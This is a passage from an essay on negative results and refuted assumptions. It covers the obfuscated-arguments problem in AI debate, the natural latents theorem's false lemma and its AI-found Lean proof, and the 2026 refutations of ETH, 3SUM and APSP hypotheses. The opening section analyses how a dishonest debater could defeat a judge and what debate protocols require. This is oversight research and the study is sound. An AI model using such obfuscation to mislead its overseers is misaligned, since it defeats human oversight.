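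Suppose a dishonest prover presents 100 steps, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each step a probability of 99%. The prover can't reliably show that any particular estimate is wrong, because 99% is the best estimate anyone could make. Treating the steps as independent gives the whole argument a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept it.

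But an estimator could treat an honest 100-step argument the same way. To win, the honest prover would have to show that some step has a probability of 100% instead of 99%, and the protocol can't reliably settle differences that small. The theorem therefore assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that slightly wrong estimates for the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. An argument that needs only a majority of 100 independent pieces of evidence is stable, because the conclusion remains almost certain if each piece is 99% likely to be right, but a chain of 100 steps that must all be true is not. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

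Brown-Cohen and colleagues didn't test whether the arguments people care about are stable, and left open how often an unstable argument has a stable replacement. Ordinary debate experiments wouldn't answer this, because they measure how often a judge reaches the right answer, which also depends on how easy the questions are and how well the debaters are trained. A direct test would collect the best honest arguments for questions with known answers and measure how much the conclusions change when the estimates do. Long mathematical proofs are an obvious problem case, since a single false lemma can invalidate the whole proof.

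### Reported failures and named requirements

The natural proofs theorem and the 2020 report on debate both give researchers a reason to stop using a method, but the theorem is more helpful for judging the next one. A researcher with a new idea for a circuit lower bound can check in an afternoon whether it relies on a property that is common and easy to test for. If it does, the idea either fails or breaks a lot of cryptography. The debate report offered no similar check, so in 2020 a researcher with new debate rules could only try to think of an obfuscated argument that defeated them. Failing to find one might have meant that the rules were good or that the researcher hadn't looked hard enough.

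The 2023 and 2025 papers closed much of this gap by stating a requirement that the original proposal lacked. An honest debater must be able to win without using much more computation than the dishonest one. Researchers could then prove that a protocol met this requirement under stated assumptions. They worked from an informal report of a failure, so it would be a mistake to dismiss such reports for being informal. The value of these reports depends on whether someone can work out which feature of the method caused the failure, which took about three years in this case.

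Knowing a requirement also gives researchers only limited guidance. The 2016 theorem on occurrence obstructions showed precisely what to avoid and suggested trying multiplicities next, but gave no reason to think they would work. Razborov and Rudich named their requirements 32 years before the November proofs, and throughout that time diagonalization was a known way to meet one of them. Nothing that Fortnow or Aaronson wrote suggests that the AI systems chose diagonalization because of the barrier. Barriers may be more useful for rejecting ideas quickly than for finding good ones, but quick rejection is still valuable in a field where a failed attempt can take years.

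## A false lemma and its repair: the natural latents theorem

A theorem can be true even if its original proof fails. In August 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on agent foundations, announced a theorem about concepts that different minds could share. Two months later Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the proof relied on a false lemma. Nobody managed to repair the proof, but in August 2026 Lorell used AI models to find a different one. A computer has checked the new proof, though Lorell thought it too ugly to write out for people.

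### Summaries that two agents can share

Two people, or a person and an AI, can make exactly the same predictions using different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one of them can be sure that the other's concepts contain their own.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities of two observations, X and Y, but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. If X is the first thousand rolls of a loaded die and Y is the next thousand, one possible latent is the die's bias. Both agents' latents must satisfy mediation, which means that anyone who knows the latent learns nothing more about Y from X. Alice's latent is "natural" if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either X or Y alone is enough to work it out. For example, the temperature of a gas can be worked out from any sizeable region of it, and once you know the temperature,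 the details of one region don't help you predict a distant one.

If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent always determines it, because everything that X and Y have in common has to pass through Bob's latent, and Alice's latent consists entirely of things they have in common. Conversely, if Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's, then Alice's latent must be natural. Bob could use either X or Y as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so X and Y must each determine Alice's latent.

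### Two definitions of an approximate latent

Real data seldom meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. H(Λ|X) is the uncertainty about a latent Λ that remains after seeing X. I(Λ;Y|X) is the part of that uncertainty that seeing Y as well would remove. There are two versions of the definition:

| | Stochastic natural latent | Deterministic natural latent |
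|---|---|---|
| Mediation error | I(X;Y\|Λ) | I(X;Y\|Λ) |
| Redundancy errors | I(Λ;Y\|X) and I(Λ;X\|Y) | H(Λ\|X) and H(Λ\|Y) |

Stochastic and deterministic natural latents differ in how they treat noise. Adding the result of an unrelated coin toss to the temperature of a gas doesn't change the stochastic errors, because neither region of the gas contains information about the toss, but it increases both deterministic redundancy errors by one bit.

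Noise makes the stochastic version awkward for translation, since Alice's latent might contain a coin toss that Bob's doesn't. In their March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell had to assume that the two latents were independent once the data were known. A post introducing the September version, also called *Natural Latents*, describes this as an "ugly and confusing caveat". The deterministic definition removes the caveat but is harder to satisfy. If some data had a good stochastic latent but no good deterministic one, a theory built on the deterministic definition would miss the stochastic latent.

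Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that this never happens. The proof is easy when the errors are exactly zero. The possible values of X and Y must then fall into separate blocks, X and Y are independent inside each block, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent.

Small errors are much harder to deal with. Suppose someone has 32 coins whose chances of landing heads rise in equal steps from 0 to 1. They pick one at random, toss it 200 times to get X, and toss it another 200 times to get Y. Neighbouring coins differ by about 3.2 percentage points, but the share of heads in 200 tosses has a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points, so X often isn't enough to identify the coin. A coarser latent, such as whether the coin favours heads, is easier to work out from X. But it is a worse mediator, because even among coins that favour heads, one that gave 190 heads in X will probably give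 many more in Y than one that gave 110. A proof of the conjecture has to show that some compromise keeps all the errors small, whatever the data.

### The lemma that failed

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever a stochastic latent has errors of at most ε, a deterministic one exists with errors of roughly ε (2ε or 3ε would be acceptable). They said they might also pay part of the money for a counterexample. In May they added a bounty for a related theorem, and *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025) mentions possible shares of the bounty for major intermediate steps.

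They closed the first bounty on 22 August because they had found a proof themselves after working on it for most of the four months. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), they wrote that they expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents".

The proof began by replacing the latent Λ with a "resampled" one, Λ′. In the coin example, this means looking only at Y and then picking a coin at random according to its probability given Y. Once Y is known, X contains no further information about Λ′, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. According to the lemma, which Wentworth and Lorell had published separately in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), the other redundancy error is at most 9ε. The rest of the proof improved the resampled latent as far as possible, and then made it deterministic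 by merging values that gave the same predictions.

The 9 came from a geometric argument. The errors are Kullback-Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. These don't behave like distances, and in particular a detour can come out shorter than the direct route. Wentworth and Lorell got round this in three steps:

1. Reveal the latent only with some small probability, and otherwise show a blank. This shrinks every error by the same factor, so it is enough to prove the lemma for tiny errors.
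2. For tiny errors, replace each divergence with a squared distance, to which it should be approximately proportional.
3. Get from the original distribution to the resampled one in three moves, each of length at most √ε in suitable units. The total length is at most 3√ε, and the square of that is 9ε.

The mistake is in step 2. The approximation works when the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1 for each outcome. Step 1 makes the probabilities small but doesn't change their ratios. Suppose an outcome has probability z in one distribution and z/100 in the other, and a second outcome has the remaining probability. For small z, the divergence is about 3.6z, but the approximation gives 1.6z. The approximation stays wrong by the same factor as z shrinks, and more extreme ratios make that factor arbitrarily large.

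The first reply to Gillen and Harwood pointed out that the neglected term goes to zero, so the flaw wasn't obviously fatal. But the quantities in the lemma go to zero just as fast. Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample to the lemma itself, in which the ratio was above 10, though the lemma's upper bound was 9. With Lorell's help they soon had examples in which the ratio grows without limit, so replacing 9 with a larger constant wouldn't fix the lemma.

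Numerical tests had suggested that the lemma was, if anything, too conservative. The worst ratio plotted in the original post was about 4. Wentworth and Lorell had come across similar counterexamples but attributed them to numerical error. Gillen and Harwood found the flaw, but one of them also blamed numerical error at first and spent a whole day looking for the bug in the code. It was reasonable to distrust ordinary computer arithmetic, because the counterexamples put almost all the probability on one outcome and, in one version, only about 10⁻⁹¹ on some of the others. Gillen and Harwood had to switch to software with adjustable precision, and they then found a bug in that software too.

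### Reasons to keep trying

The lemma was about one way of constructing a latent, whereas the theorem only requires that a suitable latent exists, so the counterexamples didn't affect the theorem. But they cast doubt on other work that used the same approximation, and the day-by-day updates under the post include an estimate of over 80% for the chance of a fatal flaw in "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

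The damage to the September paper was limited, because its translation theorems start from the deterministic definition and don't need the lemma. But Wentworth and Lorell lost their reason for thinking that the definition left nothing out.

They first tried changing how they measured errors. On 31 October, Lorell (2025) recovered a version of the lemma using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose square root is a true distance, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. They also proved, after some back and forth with a language model, that one can impose the two redundancy conditions one after the other with a total error no greater than the sum of the separate errors. Neither result was enough to restore the original theorem.

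In January 2026, Gillen and Harwood reported in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had also failed to prove the conjecture but still believed it. For many distributions, they compared the sum of the three errors for the best stochastic latent with the sum for the best deterministic one. With two possible values for X and two for Y, the deterministic total was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one. With three values each, the worst ratios clustered around 1.79, apart from a few that came from failed searches. They also had most of a proof for the case where X and Y are each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

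Their main idea for a general proof used two very simple kinds of latent, constants and copies. A constant latent has a total error of I(X;Y), the information X and Y share. A copy of X has a total error of H(X|Y), and a copy of Y has H(Y|X). If every stochastic latent had a total error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of these, the conjecture would follow.

A commenter showed that this can't work in general. Let X and Y be random strings of 2k bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. All the simple latents have an error of k bits, but the shared half is a natural latent with no error. This small-scale barrier result rules out a proof from simple latents alone and shows that a better proof has to find the shared part.

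It's hard to say how far the numerical evidence could be trusted. The false lemma had passed a numerical test too, and counterexamples to the conjecture might have existed at equally extreme probabilities. But the conjecture had other support, since it holds when the errors are zero and seemed to hold with the alternative divergence. Gillen and Harwood guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two.

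### The constant 1771 and its successors

It took seven months. Lorell had spent about a month trying out ways of using leading AI models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem he announced on 11 August 2026 is that some constant C works for every pair of variables X and Y with finitely many values. For any latent Λ, there is a function Γ of X and Y such that

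I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C × [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y)]

The left side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the expression in square brackets is the total stochastic error of Λ. Lorell's proof gave C = 1771.

A constant that large makes the theorem nearly useless for small systems. Suppose X and Y are one byte each. I(X;Y) and H(X|Y) add up to H(X), which is at most 8 bits, so either a constant latent or a copy of X has an error of at most 4 bits. With C = 1771, the theorem improves on this only if the stochastic latent has a total error below 0.0023 bits.

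Other people, also relying heavily on AI models, soon brought the constant down to 698, then 517, then 96. The latest Lean-checked version combines several contributors' work and lowers it to below 7. In the byte example, the theorem is now informative for stochastic errors of up to about 0.57 bits.

The constant C now has less room for improvement, because others were raising its lower limit. Lorell's experiments had suggested that the true constant was about 1.838. Contributors found distributions that require at least 1.948, then 1.96, and a computer-assisted proof then showed that C must be greater than 2. The January numerical searches had therefore correctly indicated that the conjecture was true but gave the wrong constant. They covered only variables with two or three values, and a factor of 2 is enough in the binary case.

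The theorem also answers the question in the bounty. If each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so a constant of 7 guarantees deterministic errors of at most 21ε, rather than the 2ε or 3ε that Wentworth and Lorell had asked for.

A further Lean proof covers any number of observations, with a constant that depends on that number. Its author noticed only after announcing it that it used a weaker kind of redundancy than intended. The weaker kind requires that one can still work out the latent when any single observation is left out, while the stronger kind requires each observation to be enough by itself. A later update covers both kinds and everything in between.

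### A stricter version that is false

One participant disliked the sum and wanted a theorem that treats mediation and redundancy separately. In this version, the deterministic latent would have to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, and its redundancy errors would be at most a constant multiple of the stochastic latent's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found a family of counterexamples.

Let X be a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time. X and Y then share 0.5310 bits of information, and anyone who sees one of them has 0.4690 bits of uncertainty left about the other. Now take a stochastic latent that reveals X one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. Its errors, and those of the two obvious deterministic latents, are:

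| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals X one time in 100 | 0.5257 | 0.0047 | 0.5304 |
| Constant | 0.5310 | 0 | 0.5310 |
| Copy of X | 0 | 0.4690 | 0.4690 |

The constant latent mediates very slightly worse than the stochastic one, so the stricter version excludes it. Every other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.4690 bits. This can be shown by placing the four combinations of X and Y at the corners of a square, so that neighbouring corners share either X or Y. A function that isn't constant must change value along at least two sides, since it has to return to its starting value on the way round. Each change adds half of 0.4690 bits to the redundancy errors.

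So the smallest redundancy error that the stricter version allows is 0.4690 bits, which is 100 times the stochastic latent's 0.00469. If the latent reveals X one time in a million, the ratio is a million, so no constant works for every case.

The sum version survives because this stochastic latent is a mixture of the two deterministic ones. It behaves like a copy of X 1% of the time and like a constant 99% of the time, and its errors are the corresponding weighted averages. Its total is therefore also a weighted average of their totals, 0.4690 and 0.5310, and an average can't be lower than both. Here the copy of X beats it outright. (Other stochastic latents aren't mixtures of this kind, which is how the true constant can be above 2.)

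The stricter version also fails only narrowly. If the deterministic latent's mediation error may be up to 10% higher than the stochastic one's, the constant latent qualifies whenever the chance of revealing X is below about 9%, and the ratio in this family never exceeds 11. The participant accepted the counterexample, then looked at a weaker statement.

### Certainty without an explanation

A proof in Lean leaves little doubt that the formal statement is true, but, as Adam Mickiewicz University's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* points out, it can't guarantee that the statement means what the mathematician intended. The mix-up over the two kinds of redundancy shows that this is a practical problem. The risk is small for Lorell's theorem because someone else had already written the conjecture in Lean by hand, and a little extra code turned Lorell's proof into a proof of that version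 too.

The proof did not provide much understanding. Lorell declined to write it out in prose, had not carefully studied how it worked, and couldn't explain the number 1771. When a commenter asked why the problem had been so difficult, Lorell did not know whether some missing theory would make the proof short or whether the conjecture wasn't a natural one.

This is a common problem with proofs that AI models write. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) note that such proofs can run to thousands of lines, which limits their use for mathematical insight, and they train language models to shorten them. But formal checking can also simplify a proof. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a theorem whose proof he still had small doubts about. Lean (2026) recounts that Johan Commelin's team verified the proof and simplified it, without fully understanding it. However,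 the team started from an argument that Scholze had written and understood, while Lorell started with a conjecture and a failed proof.

The withdrawn proof would have explained more if it had been right. It identified a particular way to get from a stochastic latent to a deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to find stochastic latents in a dataset, which is fairly easy, and then use this method to compute the deterministic ones. Knowing that a deterministic latent exists isn't enough for that, so Lorell still wants a constructive proof.

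Lorell also wants the constant to be as small as possible, both because small errors are useful and because a tighter proof may explain more. If the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on steps that have little to do with why the theorem is true, while a proof that gets close to 2 has little room for such steps. This is a sensible guess, though a nearly tight proof could be just as unreadable. The work on the constant has already helped in one respect, since the proof that gets it below 7 comes with an outline for human readers.

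It is less clear how much this matters to Wentworth's wider programme, which asks whether different minds naturally arrive at the same concepts. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell said that the missing theorem had held up their work for months. A year later, the participant who had proposed the stricter version admitted spending a great many AI tokens on the problem without thinking it especially important to the programme. Both views are reasonable, because the theorem has two uses. The first is to justify working with the cleaner definition, which only requires the theorem to be true with a tolerable constant, and it now is. The second is to find the concepts that two minds share, and for that the theorem still lacks the part that Wentworth and Lorell thought they had in 2025.

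## When an assumption behind many theorems is refuted: the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell's false lemma cast doubt on a few papers, whereas complexity theorists had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in hundreds of theorems, perhaps thousands. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that ETH is false. The theorems that assume ETH are conditional, each showing that if ETH is true, some problem takes at least a certain amount of time to solve.

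### Two hypotheses about satisfiability

ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some way of setting n variables to true or false satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause, such as "x or y or not z", has at most three variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster algorithms exist, and in August 2026 the web page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* gave the record as about 1.307ⁿ, or 2^(0.386n). ETH is the 1999 conjecture by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi that these improvements have a limit, meaning that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps.

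The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, which allows k variables per clause. The running times of the known k-SAT algorithms approach 2ⁿ as k grows. SETH is the conjecture that this is unavoidable, meaning that for every ε above zero, there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. SETH implies ETH.

The problem of finding cliques shows how a lower bound can depend on ETH. A clique of size k is a set of k points in a network that all have links to each other. Checking every set of k points among N takes about N^k steps, and ETH implies that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to something that grows more slowly than k. Suppose somebody had an algorithm that took only N^√k steps. It would also solve 3-SAT:

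1. Take a formula with n variables and 4n clauses, and split the clauses into k groups. Each group mentions at most 12n/k variables.
2. For each group, draw one point for every setting of its variables that satisfies all its clauses. This makes at most k × 2^(12n/k) points.
3. Link two points from different groups if they agree on every variable they share. A clique of size k then contains one point from each group, all in agreement, and so gives a solution to the whole formula.
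4. With k = 10,000, the algorithm finds such a clique in about 2^(0.12n) steps, ignoring a constant factor. With k = 1,000,000, it takes about 2^(0.012n).

A large enough k pushes the exponent below cn for any constant c, which contradicts ETH. (Formulas with many more clauses need an extra step, which replaces each of them with a manageable number of formulas that have few clauses.)

### The refutation of October 2026

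OpenAI's algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length, and it counts solutions as well as deciding whether any exist. Lance Fortnow describes it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it takes 2^(C × n × log log n/√(log n)) steps for some constant C. As n grows, log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c, which refutes ETH and therefore SETH.

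Anthropic published an independent refutation. OpenAI's proof came with a Lean version, which proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs designed to be simple rather than to achieve the best running time.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one form of the algorithm with a small example. Five of the eight possible settings of x, y and z satisfy both clauses, "x or y" and "y or z". If the clauses shared no variable, one could count the solutions to each separately and multiply, which saves a great deal of work in large formulas. To separate them, the algorithm replaces y in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz. The count then becomes the polynomial 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause is just "z or z", so the clauses separate and the count is 3 × 1 =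 3. Following the slope of −2 back to T = 0 gives the true count, 5. In a large formula, the hard part is to find values of T at which the formula nearly separates into independent parts, and to calculate the slopes there with little computation.

### Formulas too large to write down

The algorithm makes no practical difference. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input has to be before the algorithm does anything other than try every setting of the variables. The version with the best bound tries every setting on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. The version in the main part of OpenAI's paper does the same on all inputs with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables.

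Dias and Lima found that if the number of clauses per variable is bounded, the proof guarantees any saving over exhaustive search only when the total number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

3-SAT is as hard in practice as it was before the refutation. Practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will beat it. But ETH never guaranteed practical hardness. It describes how running time grows as the number of variables n goes to infinity, and it would have been true even if the constant c in its 2^(cn) lower bound were a billionth, which would make the bound for a million variables about one step. Engineers who expect certain formulas to be hard rely on decades of experience with solvers, and the refutation doesn't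 affect that evidence.

### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

Two other widely used assumptions were refuted in the same month. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Researchers had conjectured that nobody could lower either exponent by any fixed amount.

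*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents for 3SUM and APSP to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's Claude found the algorithm and checked the main results in Lean, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it. By 14 October, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) gave a shorter argument that lowers the exponents by less. These algorithms aren't practical either. For 3SUM on a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the hidden constants "enormous".

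Both improvements come from one algorithm for another problem. Given two large collections of sets, all drawn from a small pool of elements, it determines which pairs on a given list have an element in common. Writing each collection as a table of 0s and 1s and multiplying the tables gives the number of common elements for every pair. The new algorithm calculates only the entries on the list and shares much of the work among them. Researchers had reduced 3SUM and shortest paths to this problem and taken that as evidence that it was hard. With Claude's faster algorithm, the same reductions gave faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

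### What is left of the conditional theorems

A theorem of the form "if ETH is true, this problem is hard" remains true after ETH is refuted, but only because its premise is false. "If ETH is true, this problem is easy" is now true for the same reason, so the theorem is no longer evidence that the problem is hard. Fortnow still states the old results in their conditional form but doesn't discuss this point.

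Fortnow writes that the failure of ETH and SETH doesn't mean that what they implied is false. That is right in general, but one of the implications he gives as an example is false, namely that finding the largest clique in a network of n points takes exponential time. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Independent Set among the problems that now have subexponential algorithms. Independent Set is the search for a large set of points with no links between them. Such a set is a clique in the network that has links exactly where the original has none, so the same algorithm also finds cliques.

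The bound for cliques of a given size k is still open. A formula can describe a choice of k points among N with only about k × log N variables. But the clauses that forbid unlinked pairs then get longer as N grows, and OpenAI's algorithm needs clauses of a fixed length. Splitting the long clauses into shorter ones adds too many variables.

Fortnow's remaining example is also still an open question. SETH implied that deciding whether two of n strings of 0s and 1s have no position where both contain a 1 takes about n² steps, even if the strings are quite short. The new algorithms don't refute a hypothesis about formulas with clauses of unlimited length, and that hypothesis would still imply the same bound for longer strings.

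The reductions still hold, and they can now transfer algorithms as well as hardness. A problem gains a faster algorithm if it reduces to one that has become easier. For example, Alman and Vassilevska Williams obtain faster algorithms for finding the second shortest route through a network and for tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare RNA structures. Deciding whether three of n points in the plane lie on a line does not get a faster algorithm this way, because researchers had shown only that 3SUM reduces to that problem, not the reverse.

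Fortnow's post points out that although every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, the algorithm gives nothing new for many of them, including the travelling salesman problem, because the reductions create too many variables. The algorithm divides the exponent by a factor smaller than √(log n), so even modest growth in the number of variables can cancel the gain. For example, *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* reports that the natural way to require a connected solution takes about n log n variables. Similarly, *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) notes that the algorithm helps to satisfy as many clauses as possible when the number of clauses is proportional to n, but not in general.

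### Gasarch's replacement conjectures

On 1 November Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, suggested replacements in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026):

| Problem | Old conjecture: no algorithm much faster than | New algorithm | Gasarch's suggestion: no algorithm much faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | n^1.5 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | n^2.5 |
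| 3-SAT | 2^(cn), for some c above 0 | 2^(C × n × log log n/√(log n)) | 2^(n^c), for some c between 0 and 1 |

The same post contains a note from two years earlier about why Gasarch believed the old conjectures. Apart from his own opinion, the only support he gave was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. This turned out to be weaker evidence than it looked. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried approaches like the successful one, using different algebraic identities, without success.

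For 3SUM, Gasarch's only argument is that 1.9992 is close to 2 and that people still don't expect much improvement. He doesn't explain why the new limit should be 1.5. One possible reason comes from *Nondeterministic extensions of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and consequences for non-reducibility* (Carmosino, Gao and colleagues, 2015), which showed that a program can use about n^1.5 steps to check a suitable proof that no three numbers add up to zero. A 3SUM algorithm faster than that would beat the best known way of checking such a proof, without needing the proof. This makes 1.5 a natural place to expect difficulty, but it isn't much evidence, because nobody has shown that checking has to take that long, and a checker with access to random numbers needs only about n steps.

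The 2.5 for shortest paths has similar support, but part of it depends on ω, the exponent for multiplying matrices. The best known checking time is n^((3+ω)/2), which equals n^2.5 only if ω is 2. The best proven upper bound on ω is 9/4, which gives n^2.625. A long-known method also needs only about n^2.5 comparisons, not counting other work. The corresponding number for 3SUM is close to n, so counting comparisons would suggest a much lower limit for 3SUM than 1.5.

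Even if the new exponents are right, they may not transfer to other problems as the old ones did. Gasarch says that every 3SUM-complete problem would inherit the limit of 1.5, which is true for the tight reductions in his definition. But many known reductions guarantee only that a faster algorithm for one problem gives some speedup on another. For example, one variant of convolution took n^1.5 steps and is equivalent to 3SUM in this looser sense. An n^1.5 algorithm for 3SUM would lower 3SUM's exponent by 25%, but the variant's by only about 5%, to 1.43.

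The 3-SAT conjecture, the replacement for ETH, has much better support. In his old note, Gasarch wished for a "Cook-Levin-type theorem" for ETH. The Cook-Levin theorem shows that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would make every problem in NP fast, which he considered a better reason to believe P ≠ NP than decades of failed attempts to find such an algorithm. The 3-SAT conjecture has a similar result behind it, although Gasarch doesn't mention this. If the conjecture is false, then for every c above zero, however small, 3-SAT has an algorithm that takes 2^(n^c) steps. Fortnow notes in his post that this would make all of NP subexponential, including the travelling salesman problem. For example, if a problem in NP of size n reduces to a formula with n³ variables, choosing c = 1/6 solves it in about 2^√n steps.

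Dias and Lima provide some further support by proving that one form of OpenAI's algorithm needs at least about 2^(a√n) steps on typical random formulas, for some constant a. This lower bound doesn't apply to the algorithm's other forms.

The better-supported conjecture is also less informative. If c is 0.01, a formula with a million variables might take as few as 2^1.15 steps, so the conjecture would give very weak lower bounds.

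### Stronger replacements

Researchers who want to keep more of the old lower bounds need a stronger assumption. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, and prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε above zero. The new algorithms are still too slow to refute that claim.

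Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, most of the old bounds still hold with slightly smaller exponents. For example, if a reduction turns a formula of size s into a problem of size L = s², the hypothesis rules out algorithms that solve the problem in 2^(L^0.49) steps, whereas ETH ruled out everything substantially faster than 2^√L. But the evidence for the Satisfiability Hypothesis is still mostly that nobody has refuted it.

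We also can't use the hypothesis to distinguish running times of 2^k and 2^(k log k). To preserve such distinctions, Szeider proposed a hypothesis about finding a clique that contains one point from each row of a k × k grid of points. Trying every choice takes about 2^(k log k) steps, and he conjectures that no algorithm can do substantially better. His hypothesis would also restore the old bound for finding cliques of size k.

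Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, tries to prove lower bounds without a new conjecture, using FPT ≠ W[1], a standard assumption in the study of such problems. Under this assumption, no algorithm finds cliques of size k among N points in F(k) × N^c steps, where F is any computable function and c doesn't depend on k. In the lecture *ETH and SETH lower bounds*, Pilipczuk (2017) said that the assumption seemed too weak to separate running times such as 2^√k and 2^k. Molter nevertheless derives seven lower bounds from it, six of which match the old exponents apart from a technical condition. One advantage of the assumption is that nobody chose it to fit around the new algorithms.

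Papers can also give results under several assumptions. *Single-Exponential FPT Algorithms for Minimum Bisection and Matching Cut* (2026) derives lower bounds from three hypotheses about 3-SAT, the strongest of which is ETH. The weaker hypotheses give weaker bounds, but readers can see how much of the result would still hold after another refutation.

Such caution is reasonable, because assumptions of this kind have continued to fail. In a hypergraph, a link can join three points instead of two. Researchers had conjectured that finding k points among n, with every three of the k linked, takes about n^k steps. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) recall in *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* that the reasons for believing this included failed attempts to find a faster algorithm and that such an algorithm would also speed up other hard problems. They refuted the conjecture for k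 = 4 on 5 November. Fischer (2026) refuted it more generally in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, crediting the result almost entirely to AI.

This problem even had two barrier results. One ruled out algorithms that combine all the inputs in a single multiplication, and the other ruled out those that combine them in one fixed order. Fischer's algorithm splits the calculation into parts and uses different orders for different parts, so neither barrier applies to it.

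Fischer argues that researchers treated these hypotheses as a guide to which algorithms to look for next, never as dogmas. That fits how the 3SUM hypothesis was refuted, but many people also cited the hypotheses as reasons to believe a known algorithm was the best possible. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) draws a different lesson, that lower bounds without any assumptions are more important than ever. So far, researchers can prove strong ones only for restricted kinds of computation.

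### Doubts and preparations

At least one leading researcher had expected SETH to fail. In *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, slides for a talk he gave while at Stanford, Williams wrote "I believe SETH is false" and called this a minority opinion. He added that he had no chance of being proved wrong in his lifetime.

Ryan Williams had tried to refute SETH several times and failed, but the attempts produced other results. One led to an algorithm that beats exhaustive search at splitting a network in two so that as many links as possible connect the two parts. Another led to his 2010 circuit lower bound, which avoids all three barriers to separating P from NP. A third produced a shortest-paths algorithm that was the fastest until October 2026. Fortnow expressed a more typical view in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), where he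 wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH, but that computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove them in the near future.

Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) proved in *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* that if SETH is false, there is an algorithm that tests whether certain circuits ever output 1 faster than trying every input. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, a number of wires proportional to n, and gates that check whether enough of their inputs are 1. Abboud and colleagues pointed out that believers in SETH could read the theorem as further evidence for it, because such an algorithm seemed out of reach, while sceptics could read it as advice on what to try first. Since October, the algorithm has been proven to exist.

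Carmosino and colleagues had listed similar consequences in 2015. One is that if 3-SAT has a subexponential algorithm, some problem in the class E^NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than linearly with the input length. (E^NP contains the problems solvable in 2^O(n) steps with an oracle for NP.) The refutation of ETH made this lower bound unconditional. About a month later, Weis's result for a problem in P, a much smaller class, superseded it.

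## Negative results read as proving more than they do

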